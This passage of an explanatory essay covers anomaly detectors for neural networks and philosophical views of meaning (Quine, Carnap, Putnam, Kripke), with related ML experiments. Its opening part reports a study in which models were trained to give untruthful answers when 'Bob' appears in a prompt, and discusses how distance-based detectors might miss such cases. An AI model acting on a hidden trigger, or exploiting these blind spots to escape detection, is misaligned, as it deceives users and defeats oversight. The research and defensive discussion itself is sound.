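The simplest detectors measure how far the activations for a new input are from those for trusted inputs. In the altered clock network, the extra neuron would be inactive on the trusted pairs and active on 17 + 30. A detector could flag the network's answer to 17 + 30 without access to the correct answer or an explanation of what the neuron does.

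Deciding what counts as the same reason is harder. In the pizza network, the circle with k = 3 contributes a lot to the answer when the two inputs are equal, but very little when they differ by 29. A detector that treated this change as a new reason would raise a false alarm, but one that accepted any combination of the usual neurons could miss a mistake that involved only those neurons.

The proposal has some experimental support. Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and their anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94. However, the name always accompanied the errors, so the detector may only have been responding to an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

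Distances between activations can also mislead when the activations contain the relevant information. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) studied small transformers learning addition modulo 97. Truong briefly tripled weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, and measured how the networks' later errors changed.

Truong found that fifteen internal measurements helped predict a network's response at different points in the same training run, and then used them to look for points in separate runs where two networks would respond alike. The measurements seemed to improve the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of the placebo comparisons did at least as well. The experiment covered one task and one architecture and did not test anomaly detection. But a distance-based detector could fail in a similar way if unrelated differences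 between inputs affected the activations more than a change in the reason for the answer did.

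## Agreement on every input and sameness of meaning

Two networks can give the same answer to every addition problem modulo 59 and still calculate it differently. People often also want to know whether a machine means what they mean by a word like "dog" or "harm". Philosophers have long argued that agreement doesn't settle this. Two words can apply to exactly the same things but differ in meaning, and people who mean the same thing by a word can still apply it differently.

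### Hearts and kidneys

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) gives the standard example. The phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in meaning but perhaps apply to exactly the same animals. If they do, a vet who checked every animal for a heart would give the same list as one who checked for a kidney.

Quine was right to say only that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" perhaps apply to the same things. Insects have hearts but no true kidneys, and a patient who has lost both kidneys can live on dialysis. Philosophers usually ignore such cases, because the argument only needs two phrases that differ in meaning but happen to apply to the same things. If such phrases exist, the meaning of a phrase can't simply be the set of things it applies to.

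Quine calls this set the extension and includes in it only things that exist. Earlier sections used the word more broadly, to cover all possible inputs. In that broader sense the two phrases have different extensions, since an animal with a heart and no kidney is possible.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "intension" for something close to this broader notion. In the modern version, the intension of a term F is a function that gives its members in each possible world w, meaning each complete way things could have been:

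$$\mathrm{int}_F(w)=\{x : x \text{ is } F \text{ in } w\}$$

An animal can have two organs in four possible combinations: both, neither, or only one or the other. The phrases agree if it has both or neither, and disagree if it has only one. The labelled "HAPPY" and "SAD" faces also covered only two of four combinations, but someone can easily make a smiling face with "SAD" on it, whereas animals with only one of the organs may not exist anywhere.

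### Triangular and trilateral

A triangular figure has three angles, and a trilateral figure has three sides. Every closed figure with straight sides has as many angles as sides, so no possible world contains one that is triangular but not trilateral, or trilateral but not triangular. The two terms therefore have the same intension, but one is about angles and the other is about sides. This counts against the view that meaning is intension.

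Having three straight sides and having three angles are equivalent only for closed figures. The letter N has three straight strokes but two angles, so a program that counts strokes would disagree with one that counts angles. Two classifiers can necessarily agree on every input their designers had in mind and still disagree on other inputs a user might upload.

Gottlob Frege's notion of sense, from 1892, can distinguish even terms that are necessarily equivalent. A sense is a way of presenting what a term refers to. In Frege's example, which Quine repeats, "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both name Venus, but it took astronomical observation to discover this. Two terms differ in sense if a rational person who understands both could accept a sentence containing one but doubt the same sentence with the other in its place.

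| Pair | Same actual members | Same members in every possible world | View it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| with a heart, with a kidney | yes, by assumption | no | meaning is the set of actual members |
| triangular, trilateral | yes | yes | meaning is intension |
| bachelor, unmarried man | yes | yes | neither |

Swapping terms in a sentence can show that they differ in meaning. "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" is true, but "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a kidney" is false. Swapping "triangular" and "trilateral" in a sentence of this kind doesn't change whether it is true. However, Ann may believe that a tile is triangular without believing that it is trilateral, if she has never thought about its sides.

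The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) collects many differences of this kind. For example, "You have a 40% chance of succeeding" and "You have a 60% chance of failing" are true in the same worlds, but people are more inclined to expect success after hearing the first. Some philosophers try to explain such cases without accepting a difference in meaning. Those who accept one have not agreed on how finely to distinguish meanings. If every difference in how people recognize triangles counted as a difference in meaning, hardly any two people would mean the same thing by "triangle".

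Quine doubted that there is a clear standard for sameness of meaning. One test is to swap "bachelor" and "unmarried man" in sentences that contain "necessarily" and see whether the sentences stay true. But this shows that the terms mean the same only if "necessarily" means "true because of meaning", which is what we were trying to explain. Quine raised a related problem for Carnap's method of listing every combination of basic facts. A mechanical list would include a married bachelor, and someone would have to know the meanings already to rule that combination out.

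Writers outside philosophy sometimes use "intension" differently from Carnap. *Extensions and Intensions* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses it for the pattern in the brain that decides whether something is a tiger. Two networks that give identical answers through different internal processes have different intensions on that definition, but the same intension on Carnap's.

### Combining concepts

Sorting things into members and non-members is only one use of a concept. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) lists thirteen, including combining concepts, drawing inferences and making analogies. Combination shows what a list of members leaves out. Suppose every animal with a heart has kidneys, and every animal with kidneys has a heart. "Animals with a transplanted heart" and "animals with a transplanted kidney" still describe two different groups of patients, and nobody could work out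 either group from the original list of animals.

In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in trained systems. A sentence encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers trained one on 3.3 million pairs of matching texts, such as "physician" and "doctor", or a word and its dictionary definition. They also trained some versions on near-misses, such as a definition with "not" added. The table shows how often each version ranked the right paraphrase first among 4,000 candidates.

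| Phrase | Before training | Matching pairs only | Matching pairs and near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| red car | 33.2% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| large ant | 22.9% | 27.5% | 27.9% |
| electric car | 35.6% | 27.1% | 19.4% |
| alleged thief | 19.4% | 18.8% | 19.6% |
| toy gun | 6.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| all 4,000 phrases | 23.5% | 24.0% | 23.4% |

Each phrase in the first five rows represents hundreds of others of the same type. A red car is both red and a car, so knowing which things are red and which are cars is enough to identify the red cars. "Electric car" also depends on an unstated relation, "powered by", and a toy gun isn't a gun. Training helped with the phrases that depend only on membership and hurt the ones that depend on an unstated relation, but the overall score showed neither effect.

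Mohr and colleagues also prove that if the labels mark only which texts are equivalent, many rearrangements of the encoder's internal space satisfy every label. The labels therefore don't determine how the encoder should represent relations like "powered by". The proof doesn't by itself explain the worse scores, because any correct rule for combining phrases before the rearrangement has a counterpart that works afterwards. The experiment used one training run per version, and it doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that training harms phrases like "alleged thief" and "toy gun", whose scores barely changed.

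Texts labeled as non-matching supplied some of the missing information. An encoder trained only on matching pairs could hardly distinguish a correct definition from a negated one, with an AUROC of 0.528. Training the same design with near-misses as well raised the AUROC to 0.984. Like a cross-type image, a near-miss shows where two similar things differ.

### Shared concepts and different answers

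The opposite case, in which people share a concept but disagree, is more familiar. Two people see an animal at the end of a field at dusk. One is short-sighted and calls it a dog, while the other calls it a fox, but they may mean the same thing by "dog". Similarly, two people who understand "over 40" could disagree in 2026 about whether Maria is over 40 because one thinks she was born in 1980 and the other thinks 1990. Her birth certificate would settle the disagreement.

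We can write a person's answer as

$$\text{answer}_A(x)=C\big(b_A(x)\big)$$

where b_A(x) is what person A believes about case x after looking at it, and C is the concept. Two people with the same C will give different answers if their beliefs differ enough. If each of them misreads a random 10% of photographs on a yes/no question, independently of the other, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. A researcher who compared only their labels might conclude that they had different concepts.

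Giving both people the same information should remove disagreements about the facts and leave those about the concept. This works well for birth certificates but less well elsewhere. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes young children who watch someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short glass and a tall one, then say the tall glass contains more. Rane and colleagues conclude that the children lack the concept of volume. But the children's answers also fit another description, in which they mean the same as adults by "more" and falsely believe that a taller glass contains more.

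Quine thought this difficulty was general. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently or if "killed" meant "begat", so its truth depends on both the facts and the language. Quine argued that nobody had managed to draw a boundary between what each contributes to the truth of a sentence. If he is right, there is no definite answer to whether some disagreements between a machine and a person come from their concepts or their beliefs.

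### Twin Earth

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth has the same sensations, thoughts and brain (Putnam ignores the water in their bodies).

Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and that his double's word on Twin Earth refers to XYZ. If Oscar landed there and called the liquid "water", he would be wrong, although no one alive could have corrected him. So what a person's words apply to depends partly on the surroundings in which they learned the words, not only on what is inside their head.

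Some philosophers reply that in 1750 "water" covered both liquids. Others accept Putnam's conclusion but say that the twins still share a narrower kind of meaning, which helps explain why they behave alike.

Suppose two companies in different countries each train a network to recognize the local edible mushroom. The two mushrooms are different species but look identical, and by chance the training photographs match pixel for pixel. If the companies also use the same code and random seed, the networks end up with the same weights and agree on every photograph. Both will classify a photograph of the second country's mushroom as the species they were trained to recognize, but only the second company's network will be correct.

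Comparing outputs or weights could not reveal this difference, because the outputs and weights are the same. To learn what each label refers to, we would have to look at where the training photographs came from. The difference would matter to someone deciding whether to eat the mushroom if only one of the species were edible.

### Gavagai

In a thought experiment from 1960, Quine imagines a linguist learning a language that no outsider has studied. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that it means "rabbit", tests the guess many times, and eventually predicts perfectly when speakers will accept the word.

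Even complete agreement about when a word applies can leave open what it refers to. "Gavagai" could refer to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts, or to rabbit stages, which are short slices of a rabbit's existence. Whenever a rabbit is present, its attached parts and current stage are too, so the speaker would say yes and no on the same occasions under all three translations. The case of heart and kidney is different, because one phrase would apply to some possible animal and the other would not.

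A linguist could try to tell whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part" by pointing at a rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai. The answer should be yes if the word means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part". But the linguist also has to translate the word for "same". If that word means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker who refers to rabbit parts will answer yes too. Quine argues that we can always adjust the translation of other words to keep an unusual translation of "gavagai".

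Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares this with an image classifier that learned to use "wolf" for snow because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. The comparison is loose because the classifier learned an ordinary shortcut, which more varied inputs can correct. A single photograph of a wolf on grass would show which feature the classifier used, but no photograph would distinguish a rabbit from its attached parts.

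Rane and colleagues use Quine's argument to support what they call concept alignment, which means getting AI systems to understand the world through the same concepts as people. They argue that fluent use of language isn't enough to show shared understanding, and that we should look for an underlying structure of shared concepts. They suggest connecting words to sight and other senses, and letting people and machines correct misunderstandings as they talk.

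These suggestions are sensible, but Quine's argument supports them less than it seems to, because it applies to people as well as machines. It would also apply to any structure we found inside a network, since we would have to translate that structure into our own words. Rane and colleagues set a more reachable goal of communication that works as well as it does between people. They point out that one person may associate "apple" with a sweet red fruit and another with a sour green one, yet the two can still buy apples for each other.

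### Plus and quus

Kripke's problem, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, concerns what makes an answer correct. Suppose Ann has never added a number above 56. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

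| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. Even if Ann has worked out all of them correctly, her answers fit both rules. The sceptic claims that to be consistent with what she meant before, she should now answer 5.

This resembles the earlier problem of choosing between classifiers that fit the same labels, but Kripke is asking what fact about Ann's past makes 125 the right answer, given what she meant. He is not asking what she will say next, since everybody expects her to say 125.

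Mistakes show the difference between predicting someone's answers and knowing what she means. Suppose we know that Ann will answer 115, because she adds 8 and 7, writes down the 5 and forgets to carry the 1. Our prediction is perfect, but her answers alone don't determine whether she meant plus and made a mistake, or meant some other rule and followed it correctly.

### Dispositions, simplicity and communal practice

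One reply is that Ann meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125 if asked. Kripke objects that people's dispositions are finite and include mistakes. If Ann added one digit every second for 80 years, she would get through about 2.5 billion digits, so she has no disposition to give the sum of two longer numbers. To work out what she would say with unlimited time and perfect concentration, we would already need to know her rule, because otherwise we couldn't tell which changes to her would improve her concentration and which would change her rule.

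In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) give a shorter objection, asking how anyone knows that Ann has a disposition to add rather than to "quadd". This is weaker than Kripke's point, because it concerns our knowledge of her disposition. We can often find out a network's disposition, because its weights fix its output for every input it accepts. The altered clock network in the previous section, for example, did go wrong on 17 + 30. But we can't tell from the weights which outputs are errors.

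Simplicity is a good reason to predict that Ann will say 125, but it is less clear how simplicity could make plus the rule she meant. David Lewis suggested a way, arguing that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for what our words refer to. But people often mean rules with awkward exceptions. For example, a car park might charge $2 an hour up to a maximum of $10 a day. Someone who has never stayed longer than five hours has only seen prices that also fit the simpler rule "$2 times the hours". The simpler rule is wrong, and the owner can point to the sign to show this, but Kripke's sceptic would then ask what the words on the sign mean.

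Kripke's own answer appeals to other people. If Ann said 5, her teacher would correct her, and we say that she means plus because she fits into a community that checks and corrects its members' sums. This explains how a person can be wrong about a rule she sincerely tries to follow. But the community has also done only finitely many sums. For two very long numbers that nobody has added, the answer seems to depend on what the community would say, which brings back the problem with dispositions. This account also makes it hard to explain how everyone could be wrong at once.

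Barman and colleagues contrast people, who belong to an ongoing practice of correction, with language models, which face a fixed set of questions and answers in a test. That is true of the test, but developers and users correct models all the time. The communal answer is probably more useful for deciding what standard to hold a machine to than for finding out whether it will meet that standard on the next input.

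### Language models on longer sums

Barman and colleagues also trained several small language models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer numbers. The rule for addition doesn't change with length, so they argue that a model that had learned it should keep working or get worse gradually. The table shows the share of completely correct answers.

| Model and help given | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
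|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, none | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B, none | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, extra number features | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, none | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, extra number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

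The extra features describe each number's size and digits, and the column markers show which digits belong together. Neither includes instructions for carrying. Even so, the markers raised accuracy on the longest numbers from 0% to 34.2%, so part of the problem was probably finding the right digits to add.

We would not expect occasional slips to make Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy drop suddenly to zero on 22-digit numbers. With a constant error rate per digit, its accuracy on them would have been about 74% if all the familiar sums had 20 digits, and about 55% if they averaged only 10.

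A sudden drop in performance doesn't prove that the model learned a different rule. A calculator with an eight-digit display can add 99,999,998 and 1 but not 99,999,999 and 1. We say that it adds and has run out of space, but its behaviour also fits the rule "add, unless the answer has nine digits, in which case show an error". We prefer the first description because we know what the calculator's designers intended and which part ran out of space. Nobody designed the steps inside a trained network, so we would have to find the part that fails.

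Barman and colleagues ran two other experiments on larger models, and the results suggest that these models have trouble carrying out a rule. They asked the models to turn a word problem into a formula, such as (a − b − c) × d for the money from selling eggs, then apply the formula to new numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas out of 214. It got the right answer with 181 of those 191 on ordinary numbers, but with only 90 on much larger numbers. The formulas were the same in both cases, so the model failed at the arithmetic.

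They also gave models an explicit procedure for adding one column at a time. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on 5-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit ones. With a constant rate of slips per digit, it would have fallen to 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%, which isn't far off. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%, when the same calculation gives about 25%, so something else must have gone wrong as well. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct answers on 5-digit numbers came with correct intermediate steps; in the other 66, it reached the right sum without correctly following the procedure.

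Looking at the wrong answers would help choose between the explanations. If a model dropped every digit after the twentieth, that would look like a rule with a limit. If it lined up the columns correctly but sometimes failed to carry, that would look like Ann's mistake. But Barman and colleagues mainly report whether the whole answer was right, and they acknowledge that their tests mix two abilities, reading longer numbers and adding them. The models they tested are small or fairly old, and none is a frontier model from 2026.

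These results are evidence about what the models will do with longer numbers, which is an ordinary prediction problem. They can't settle Kripke's sceptical question, which would remain open even if a model added correctly at every length anyone tried.

### The view that only the extension matters

One could reasonably argue that the difference between agreement on every input and sameness of meaning doesn't matter for safety. If two classifiers give the same label to every possible input, replacing one with the other changes no decision and so causes no new harm. Quine wrote that for most purposes, agreement in extension is "the nearest approximation to synonymy we need care about".

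The argument is sound if "extension" covers every possible input, but it fails if the term covers only actual members. For example, a hospital could use a kidney detector to find most patients with hearts, but it would miss a dialysis patient whose kidneys had been removed. If the inputs may change, we therefore need something like Carnap's intension.

We also have to choose the right inputs and outputs to compare. The two mushroom networks agree on every photograph, but people eat the mushrooms, so the relevant extension is a set of mushrooms. Two medical forecasting systems might always calculate the same probability, but one might report a 40% chance of success and the other a 60% chance of failure. If patients choose differently after reading the two reports, the systems are not interchangeable, and we should count the wording as part of the output.

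With these changes, the view can handle most of the examples in this section. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" still have different extensions, but if no behaviour could ever reveal which one a system refers to, it is hard to see how the difference could hurt anyone. Concepts that agree now can still diverge when engineers retrain a system or combine its concepts in new ways, as "transplanted heart" and "transplanted kidney" do. An engineer planning such changes needs to know how the concepts will behave afterwards, and can't work that out from their present members.
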